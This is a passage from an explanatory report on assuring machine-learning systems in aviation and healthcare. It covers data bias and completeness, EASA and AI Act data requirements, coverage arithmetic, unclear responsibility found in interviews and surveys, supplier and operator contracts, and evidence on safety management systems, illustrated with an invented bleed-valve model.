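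Pulse oximeters are a case of faulty measurement. These devices shine light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared their readings with blood tests taken within ten minutes. They looked at readings of 92% to 96%, which usually reassure doctors, and counted how often the blood test gave less than 88%:

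| Patients | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| 178 other hospitals | 17.0% | 6.2% |

Recorded race is a rough guide to skin colour, so the study could not show how the error varies with skin tone. The figures still matter for machine learning because many hospital models use oximeter readings as inputs. If developers also use the readings as ground truth, the model's inputs and test labels will share the error, and testing will not reveal it.

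A weak data requirement helped the problem persist. In its 2013 guidance for testing oximeters, the FDA asked for at least ten volunteers, including two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. Two people are too few to detect a moderate difference between groups. In January 2025 the agency proposed testing on at least 150 participants with a range of skin tones.

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested eight pedestrian detectors for road vehicles on 8,311 street images in which they had labelled people's age, sex and skin tone. The miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. Children may have been rare in the training images, and they are also smaller, so they take up fewer pixels. Adding more pictures of children would help with their rarity but perhaps not with their size, which could call for a better camera or a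 lower speed near schools.

Clothing can matter as much as age. In January 2025, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on night-time tests of three cars with automatic braking. Two cars hit a pedestrian dummy in 84% and 88% of runs, and the third hit it once. Reflective strips, which road workers wear to be visible to drivers, made the two cars' performance worse. An audit covering only age, sex and skin colour would not have included the strips.

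Checking for bias in combined demographic groups can reveal more than checking one group at a time. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested AI on chest X-rays from five datasets. The AI missed disease in disadvantaged groups more often than radiologists did, and its miss rates were even higher for combined groups such as Black women.

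Dividing the data into groups leaves fewer cases in each, however. Suppose five of the 40 failures in the bleed-valve test came from older engines, and the model caught three of those five. Its catch rate for older engines would be 60%, with a 95% interval from 23% to 88%. The airline could not tell whether the model detects failures in older engines poorly or missed two by chance. Before anyone collects the data, an audit plan should therefore state how many cases each group needs.

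### The steps of data governance

In a learned model, the training data take over much of the role of written requirements. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) attributes the shortcomings of existing aviation standards to this change. Through its data objectives, EASA tries to hold the data to a discipline comparable to that for written requirements.

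The applicant first lists the parameters that define the operational design domain (ODD), with their ranges and dependencies, and experts in the model and the surrounding system review the list. The applicant then sets data quality requirements for each parameter, such as accuracy, origin, age and relevance to the intended use. The bleed-valve supplier might require 500 histories from desert routes, none more than five years old.

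Provenance is the record of where the data came from. EASA wants applicants to trace each data set back to its source and to be able to repeat every operation performed on it. If the data come from another organisation, the applicant may start tracing at a later stage but must explain how the source was managed before that. The explanation is worth reading closely because the purchased file alone would not show, for example, that the supplier's valve histories came from an airline that replaced suspicious valves before they could fail.

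Cleaning the data can introduce errors. EASA mentions filling gaps with the average value as one common method. This could be dangerous for the bleed-valve model, because an average pressure reading is a healthy one. If a sticking valve tends to interrupt the readings, filling the gaps would erase evidence of the fault. Removing outliers carries a similar risk, since a pressure spike might be a sensor fault or the first sign of valve failure. Somebody who knows valves should look at a sample of the data the developers filled in or removed.

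Labelling needs written rules too, even when an outside firm does it. The airline could ask a second workshop to examine 100 valves without knowing the first workshop's verdicts. If the two disagree on 15 of them, the supplier needs to define failure more clearly before trying to improve the model.

The data must then be both complete and representative. A data set is complete if it contains all the conditions that matter, and representative if it contains them in the right proportions. Suppose one flight in 1,000 passes through volcanic ash. A representative set of 2,000 histories would include about two such flights, too few to train or test a model on ash. A set with 200 would cover ash properly but distort the overall miss rate. The supplier can use a representative set to estimate that rate and a separate, enriched set for the rare conditions.

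Test data must also be independent of the data used in development. For safety-related uses, EASA asks that no data point appear in both. That may not be enough for the airline, because the supplier could cut each valve's history into several periods of 50 flights, then train on one period and test on the next. No data point would appear twice, but the model would be tested on valves that were also in its training data. Keeping all of a valve's records, and preferably all of an aircraft's, in the same set would be safer.

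Change control is the last step, and it continues for as long as the model is in use. Data can also change after approval without anyone editing them. In the Journal of System Safety, Carter et al. say that a change to the data should prompt a review of the data requirements, safety requirements and ODD, and that any new requirement needs matching tests. They also want developers to tell the certification authority about remaining gaps. A white paper on creating data sets from the European research project JARVIS (2026) recommends version control and continued monitoring for bias.

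An airline that buys a model will carry out few of these steps itself, but it can ask the supplier about them. EASA suggests that authorities ask how an applicant selected, labelled and protected its data, and whether the data are representative. The airline could include the same questions in a purchase contract.

### Measuring completeness

EASA commissioned research into whether data completeness and representativeness can be measured reliably. *MLEAP*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, summarises the two-year project, which ended in May 2024. The team, from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software firm Numalis, found more than 15 factors that influence the two properties and reviewed over 80 references. It tried the most promising methods on small practice datasets, then larger ones, and finally on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic instructions,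 spotting damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

The methods gave useful results for tables and images but not for speech. None could isolate any of the 15 factors, and all required careful interpretation by experts. Galibert and colleagues conclude that no single method is sufficient. They recommend using the operational design domain (ODD) to decide what data to collect, then using the trained model's errors to find what is still missing.

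This is a modest result for a control that many tables list without detail. An auditor can verify in an afternoon that a supplier has a data policy, but judging whether the data are complete takes someone who knows the operation, and two experts may reasonably disagree.

### The arithmetic of coverage

One method that EASA describes divides the ODD into boxes and counts the data points in each. Suppose the bleed-valve supplier chooses eight conditions, such as outside temperature, flight length, valve age and dust, and divides each into five levels. The number of boxes is:

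5<sup>8</sup> = 390,625

The supplier's 10,000 histories could fill at most 2.6% of the boxes. Some boxes represent impossible combinations, but removing even nine tenths of all the boxes would leave about 39,000.

Software testers often settle for pairwise coverage, which requires every level of each condition to occur at least once with every level of each other condition. Eight conditions form 28 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 combinations of levels:

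28 × 25 = 700

A single valve history covers 28 of these at once, because it has one level of each condition. Fifty well-chosen histories are enough to cover all 700, but they cover much less of the larger combinations:

| Conditions combined | Possible combinations | Most that 50 histories can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 700 | 100% |
| 3 | 7,000 | 40% |
| 4 | 43,750 | 8% |
| 8 | 390,625 | 0.01% |

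Pairwise coverage would have exposed the lack of desert histories. It would also have exposed less obvious gaps, such as data that includes old valves and dusty routes but no old valves on dusty routes. Some evidence suggests that testing pairs of conditions catches many faults in ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, found that one or two conditions were enough to trigger roughly 70% to 97% of the failures in several kinds of program. Pairwise coverage could still miss a fault that appears only when an old valve is used on a dusty route after short stops.

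A learned model may handle a combination correctly once and fail on it the next time, which an ordinary program normally will not do. The bleed-valve model, for example, may catch one failing valve in a box and miss the next. One example per pair therefore shows that the data exist but gives almost no information about the miss rate. By the rule of three, the supplier would need 30 failing valves without a miss to show that the miss rate for a pair is below 10%. Even if every valve counted towards 28 pairs, this would take at least 25 × 30 = 750 failing valves, or more than 12 years at the airline's five a month. The 40 failures in the invented test average 1.6 per pair.

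The airline therefore has to choose which combinations deserve the effort, and a hazard analysis can guide that choice. If engineers know that sand and frequent engine starts wear the same part of the valve, the data should include 30 failures for that pair before it includes two for most others.

### Article 10 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes much of this a legal requirement for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers must state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, examine the data for biases that could affect health and safety or lead to discrimination, and identify gaps. Stating assumptions could have exposed the use of cost as a proxy for illness, if someone had then questioned them. Article 10 also specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as happens when a database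 lists every deferred valve as "no fault found".

Under a recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, data should be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 10 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A model developed with poor data could therefore stay in service for years, and the exemption gives its owner a reason not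 to redesign it.

Article 10 will not apply directly in aviation, but the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. Under the 2026 regulation, AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as efficiency or convenience is not a safety component, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is. The bleed-valve model could therefore count as one even if a supplier says it merely saves inspections, because a wrong deferral could endanger health and safety.

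Subgroup audits also raise a privacy problem, because a hospital cannot compare error rates by ethnicity without recording ethnicity. The new Article 4a allows organisations to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. This permission previously covered only developers of high-risk systems, and the European Union extended it to users of those systems and to other AI. Organisations must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A hospital that repeats the audit two years later may have to collect the data again.

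### Results after correction

Correcting a label can greatly reduce bias. The manufacturer of the health software worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to repeat their analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the developers combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This analysis compared scores on existing records, so it does not show how many patients received better care.

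In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested three companies' commercial software for classifying faces as male or female, after an earlier audit had published its error rates. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen from between 20.8% and 34.7% to between 1.5% and 17.0%. The companies had changed their software as well as their data, and they knew which test to expect. Two companies that the first audit had left out had error rates of 22.5% and 31.4% for the same group, which suggests that being audited made a difference.

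Rebalancing a data set has a less certain effect. In the MLEAP project, Galibert and colleagues tried two ways of handling unbalanced data for the drone collision-avoidance model, and neither clearly improved its performance on new cases. A supplier that adds desert histories should therefore retest the model on desert valves.

All these results concern changes to data or models. No published study appears to have established whether governance records reduce errors in use. A researcher could compare the error rates of similar models whose suppliers do and do not keep such records, but suppliers who keep them are probably careful in other ways that also reduce errors. A better test would be to give auditors the same data set with planted flaws, provide full records to only half of the auditors, and compare how many flaws each group finds. For now, the case for keeping records is that auditors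 can hardly find a missing route or a doubtful label without them.

### Conditions nobody listed

Every completeness check compares the data with a list of conditions, so it cannot detect a condition missing from that list. If seal material is not one of the eight conditions, all 390,625 boxes could be full and the data could still contain only the old seal. Plotting the data to look for empty regions does not help either, because the plot has no axis for a condition that nobody recorded.

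Expert review improves the list but cannot prove that it is complete. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, notes that EASA gives developers no format or method for defining the ODD, and proposes one. A common method would at least make suppliers' lists easier to compare.

The usual reply is that developers need not foresee everything if the system limits the damage. EASA requires ODD monitoring in use and lets applicants set a narrower range for the model than for the whole system. A handbook from ECSS (2024), the European standards body for space projects, recommends a "safety cage" of conventional software that surrounds the model and checks what it does.

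These controls differ in how much they depend on the list. An ODD monitor would probably miss the new seal, but if the manufacturer gave the seal a new part number, a rule that allows deferrals only for part numbers in the training data would stop the model as soon as the seal arrived.

A limit on consecutive deferrals is the control that depends least on the list. If engineers must open every valve after two deferrals of 50 flights, a faulty valve that the model keeps passing can fly for at most 100 flights before someone looks at it, whatever the reason for the mistake. However, engineers will also open many sound valves, and 100 flights may be too many for a valve that is about to stick.

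## Interviews, surveys and reviews of safety management in practice

A limit on consecutive deferrals works only if somebody keeps it in place. A maintenance manager who is short of engineers may want to raise the limit from two to four, and people need to know who can refuse. Ziakkas and colleagues call this problem role ambiguity in the fourth row of their table, and list clearer policy as the control. Sensor readings and data audits do not show whether people know who decides, so most of the evidence comes from asking them.

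### Unclear responsibility

*Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 12 Dutch professionals from ten public organisations. Half were data scientists or managers at organisations that use machine learning, and half worked for agencies that supervise its use. The researchers asked open questions about risks and how to reduce them, then sorted 328 passages from the transcripts by theme.

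In six of the 11 interviews, people described the assignment of responsibility as a source of danger. A data scientist said that whoever is responsible should have a chance to prevent the accident. A manager at a supervising agency worried about overlap, because people who know that others are also responsible tend to think "it will probably be all right".

Overlapping responsibilities are a problem for policies that name many owners. The Flight Safety Foundation wants separate owners for model performance, decisions and corrective action, among other things. When the new seal arrives at the invented airline, each of these three owners could reasonably expect another to suspend deferrals.

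Companies that develop machine learning have similar gaps. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies. Most interviewees researched, reviewed or managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and two were engineers. One product manager did not know whether researchers or product managers should check that a test data set was representative. Others said that the team that finds a problem may have no power to fix it, and that product teams earn credit for launches. A program manager wondered, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?" when describing teams that set their own standards.

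Both samples are small, and Rismani and colleagues recruited theirs through personal contacts and recommendations, so neither study can show how common the problem is. Self-reports are still better evidence of role ambiguity than of most other hazards. If two colleagues name different people as the owner of a decision, their roles are unclear, whichever is right. But interviews cannot show how many errors this ambiguity causes.

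Delfos and colleagues also list subjects that their interviewees did not raise, such as explicit safety goals and the tendency of systems to become riskier over time. These omissions are weaker evidence because the researchers asked about risks only in general terms. An interviewee may have had clear safety goals and seen no reason to mention them.

### Signing for an automated check

EASA surveyed aviation professionals who work with AI, or whose work it affects, about eight hypothetical scenarios. The survey ran for three weeks and closed in January 2024, and *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports the answers of 231 people. The respondents volunteered, and about three quarters worked directly with AI, so they may not represent the industry.

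In one scenario, which resembles the bleed-valve case, a drone scans an aircraft's structure and an AI system marks each section green, amber or red. A maintenance expert checks the amber sections by hand, then signs off the whole aircraft as airworthy. Of the 199 people who rated how far they would accept relying on the AI assessment, 49% were in favour, 35% were against and the rest had no opinion.

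EASA asked those against for their reasons, and at least 47 of their 283 remarks concerned responsibility or accountability. One respondent was willing to sign that the automated check had taken place, but not that its result was correct. The airline could make this distinction on its forms, with separate boxes for "I followed the model's advice" and "I judged this valve from its pressure chart", so that an investigator would know what the signature meant.

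In another scenario, an AI air traffic controller fails and two aircraft come too close, without further consequences. A human colleague had been coordinating traffic into and out of the same sector. Respondents chose one party as responsible and one as accountable:

| Party | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic service provider | 34% | 39% |
| Designer of the AI system | 23% | 13% |
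| Approval or oversight authority | 16% | 27% |
| Manufacturer of the AI system | 15% | 15% |
| Human controller | 13% | 6% |

Berlenga concludes that professionals hold the deploying organisation responsible first, but that ranking depends on EASA having listed the designer and the manufacturer as separate options. Together, those two received 87 votes for responsibility, compared with 79 for the service provider. Opinions also differed between responsibility and accountability, so a policy that uses both words needs to define them. Of 231 respondents, 227 wanted accountability to be regulated, but they did not agree on who should bear it.

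Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI* reports the survey's most quoted result, that around two thirds of respondents rejected at least one proposed use of AI. The actual count was 171 of 231, or 74%, but this includes anyone who accepted seven scenarios and rejected only one.

### What a policy can and cannot settle

Delfos and colleagues take four conditions for effective control from Nancy Leveson, whose theory is the basis of STPA. The person in control must know the goal and the safety limits, be able to act, understand how the system works, and be able to see its current state. For the maintenance engineer, a written policy can meet the first condition by stating that no aircraft may leave with a faulty valve, and can help with the second by letting her overrule the model without asking a manager. She also needs training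 on the model's past mistakes to understand how it works, and the results of random inspections to see its current state.

To test whether the airline's policy is clear, the safety office could ask ten people separately who has the authority to suspend deferrals on a Sunday night. If six name the duty manager, three the safety manager and one the supplier, the roles are unclear, even if the manual defines them. The office could go further with a drill, announcing an invented new part number and timing how long it takes for somebody to block deferrals for it. Like planted errors, the drill must not affect real maintenance. None of the interview studies or surveys described here compared errors before and after an organisation clarified its roles.

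People must also be willing to use their authority. A June 2026 EASA report on working conditions and safety drew partly on staff surveys. According to Aviation Today's *EASA report exposes safety reporting divide and rising aircrew fatigue concerns*, respondents worried about their careers, their contracts and how their organisation would react to a safety report. EASA noted that such perceptions do not translate directly into measurable safety outcomes. An engineer on a short contract could have the same worries about suspending a programme that saves her employer money.

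The survey does not show whether she would, because EASA invited pilots, cabin crew and operational control staff, not maintenance engineers. The European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF) shared the survey with its affiliates (ETF, *EASA report highlights fatigue and communication issues as key aviation safety concerns*, 2026), so union members may make up a large share of respondents.

### Knowledge split between supplier and operator

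Roles are sometimes unclear because no single organisation knows enough to do the job. Delfos and colleagues heard that private suppliers make it harder to tell who is accountable and often know less about the setting in which staff will use the system. Public bodies also misread each other's data. One citizen kept receiving wrong decisions until everyone involved met and discovered that the organisation receiving the data understood it differently from the one that issued it.

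American rules give airlines the duty to run an SMS and to look for new hazards in their operating environment. For mechanical parts, the National Academies describe a working arrangement in which airlines, manufacturers and maintenance firms often cooperate to spot wear before it becomes dangerous. A purchased model needs similar cooperation, because each side has only part of what it takes to deal with drift:

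| Task | Supplier | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sees the readings and the advice, perhaps from many airlines | Sees what engineers find when they open valves |
| Diagnose | Knows which valves and routes are in the training data | Knows which valves have the new seal |
| Correct | Can retrain the model | Can suspend deferrals |

Suppose the airline opens 200 deferred valves at random and finds four faulty ones, although the original test suggested there would be fewer than one. Forty of the 200 valves have the new seal, including all four faulty ones. If the seal made no difference, the chance of this would be:

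(40 ÷ 200) × (39 ÷ 199) × (38 ÷ 198) × (37 ÷ 197) ≈ 0.0014, or about 1 in 700

The airline now has good reason to suspend deferrals for valves with that seal. The supplier could not have calculated this, because its logs contain neither the inspection results nor the part numbers. But the airline cannot tell why the model misses these faults, and only the supplier can check whether the training data included valves with the new seal. If it included none, retraining is the likely remedy, but if it included many, the airline should first check whether its mechanics are fitting the seal correctly.

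A contract can close much of the gap:

| Term | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Supplier lists the part numbers and routes in the training data, with the number of failures for each | Airline blocks deferrals for anything not on the list |
| Airline can export every estimate with the valve's serial number and the model version | Airline links advice to workshop findings |
| Airline returns confirmed findings within 30 days, including those from random inspections | Supplier learns about faults that the model missed |
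| Supplier reports serious errors found at any customer | Airline acts before it has the same failure |
| Supplier announces each new version and keeps the old one available | Airline reviews the change and can reverse it |
| Airline may suspend deferrals at any time without a penalty | Cost does not delay the decision |

The last term matters most if the airline pays the supplier for each inspection it avoids, because the supplier then loses income whenever the airline suspends deferrals. A contract can make the supplier pay for some of the consequences, but it cannot remove the airline's own SMS duty.

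Suppliers may object that their training data are trade secrets or belong to other airlines. The National Academies acknowledge that air carriers' data can include proprietary information, whether the carriers' own or equipment manufacturers'. An American programme for sharing safety data among airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA took more than 15 years to develop, partly because its members had to build trust. The terms above require suppliers to share less than that programme does, because a table of part numbers and failure counts shows where the training data have gaps without revealing anyone's sensor histories.

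The National Academies say that changing flight-critical software to record more data is expensive after certification. They recommend that the FAA decide early how applicants should show that their planned data are suitable for safety assurance, so that designers can build in the necessary sensors. The bleed-valve software runs on the ground and would be easier to change, but the airline still has more bargaining power before it signs the contract.

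### Small operators

A regional airline with a dozen aircraft might confirm six faulty bleed valves a year and employ no data scientist. Hiring one would not solve its main problem of having too few confirmed faults to track the model's miss rate. The airline would need 65 years to collect the 390 faulty valves required to detect a rise in that rate from 2% to 4%. Even if the model missed one fault in five and the airline eventually confirmed them all, the chance of a year without a miss would be 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or 26%.

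Such an airline has to rely on evidence from elsewhere and on controls that need no statistics. It can ask the supplier for miss rates from all customers, separated by valve type and route. A maintenance manager can enforce a fixed limit on deferrals and a list of approved part numbers without understanding the model. The airline could also use the model only to bring inspections forward. It would lose the savings from deferrals, but a wrong "healthy" estimate could no longer cancel a scheduled inspection.

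Consultants can help set this up, but a data scientist told Delfos and colleagues that much of the knowledge about machine learning comes from temporary consultants and is lost when they leave. The contract should therefore require written instructions, and one of the airline's own staff should do the first review while the consultant watches.

### Developers' views of hazard analysis

Rismani and colleagues also asked their 30 interviewees about FMEA and STPA. The interviewer introduced each method for about five minutes and then discussed it for about ten. The example for FMEA was a car tyre, and the example for STPA was a new surgical technique. The order of the two methods alternated between interviews.

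Participants liked the structure both methods would give to their work. Many already knew something like FMEA. They expected STPA to require more training and more coordination between teams, and wanted concrete evidence of its benefits before trying it. A researcher said it is very difficult to get people to write down a model of their entire system, which is one of the early steps in an STPA. A product manager thought companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person".

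Rismani and colleagues report that in an earlier, less favourable study, Martelaro's team interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools cannot readily support machine learning. The obstacles included a lack of incentives for teams and the pace of the industry. Martelaro's team still thought some framework was necessary.

After a five-minute introduction, people can say whether a method appeals to them, but not how many hazards it would help them find or how many hours it would take. None of the 30 participants had expertise in safety engineering, and most came from large multinational technology companies. An airline's safety staff might find STPA more familiar but have more trouble understanding the model.

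### Whether an SMS reduces accidents

The developers' demand for evidence also applies to the SMS itself. *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012), written for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), searched seven databases and found 2,009 articles, of which 37 met the criteria. Of these, 23 dealt with injuries at work and only 14 with rare but severe accidents. Just two of the 14 were about aviation.

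In two studies, one from manufacturing and one from the chemical industry, companies with a certified SMS had significantly lower accident rates. Thomas concludes that an SMS appears to reduce accidents in high-risk industries. But studies differed on which parts of an SMS matter. One on construction found that incident investigation, audits, subcontractor management and safety incentives mattered, while another on American manufacturers found that identifying hazards, tracking controls and promoting health did.

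The evidence on severe accidents was weaker, and only four of the 14 studies used objective measures. In one, scores from a standard audit of safety management did not predict injuries or leaks of dangerous substances. Another found no real relationship between everyday safety performance and severe accidents, so an airline cannot assume that its bleed valves are in good order because few of its mechanics are injured.

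Few of the 37 studies had a strong design. The only randomised trial did not measure safety outcomes. Sixteen studies had no comparison group, and in studies that compared companies, those seeking certification may already have been better run. Eighteen relied entirely on self-report, often using one questionnaire to measure both the SMS and its results. A manager who is proud of her SMS may rate both its training and the company's safety record highly. If enough managers do this, survey results will show a link between good training and good safety even where none exists.

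The usual reply is that weak measurement is not evidence of no effect. Thomas suggests that the results for severe accidents are probably unclear because such accidents are rare, and some arithmetic supports this. Suppose two equally large groups of airlines differ only in whether they have an SMS, and the SMS halves accidents from two a year to one. Over five years, researchers would expect 15 accidents in total. To keep the chance of a false positive below 5%, they could claim an effect only if the SMS group had three or fewer of the 15. Even though the SMS halves accidents, this would happen only about 21% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, they would need about 54 accidents, or 18 years of data. Since ICAO now requires an SMS for all airlines that fly internationally, a comparison group without one would also be hard to find.

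Thomas also cites the remark that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes, because logic and established principles are enough to justify some measures. This is a fair defence of the basic idea that an organisation should look for hazards and act on them. It is less convincing for any particular document or committee, because an SMS has many parts rather than a parachute's one obvious function, and the studies disagree on which parts work.

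A company can also have an SMS without using it well. Safety culture researcher Mark Fleming told Canadian parliamentarians that the maturity of a company's culture determines how effective its SMS is, according to openparliament.ca. The ATSB's *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems* notes that several recent aviation investigations identified significant problems with how organisations introduced and used their SMSs. The bureau is now documenting common deficiencies, which may help a safety manager more than another comparison of companies with and without an SMS.

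### Paperwork and safety work

Critics of formal safety management argue that paperwork can displace safety work. Delfos and colleagues cite Leveson's warning against a "paperwork culture", in which organisations put effort into explaining on paper that a system is safe at the expense of making it safe. In four of their interviews, people described checklists as potentially dangerous, and one said that because of them, "people stop thinking" about safety.

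This is opinion from a few interviews, and nobody in the study measured how much time the paperwork took or what staff would otherwise have done. For example, if the airline's engineers spend ten hours a month filling in forms about the model, they could instead judge 40 planted cases at 15 minutes each.

A safety manager can identify useful records by asking what decision each one has changed in the past year, or what it would stop. For example, the list of part numbers in the training data can stop a deferral, but an attendance list for the automation bias course may have changed nothing.
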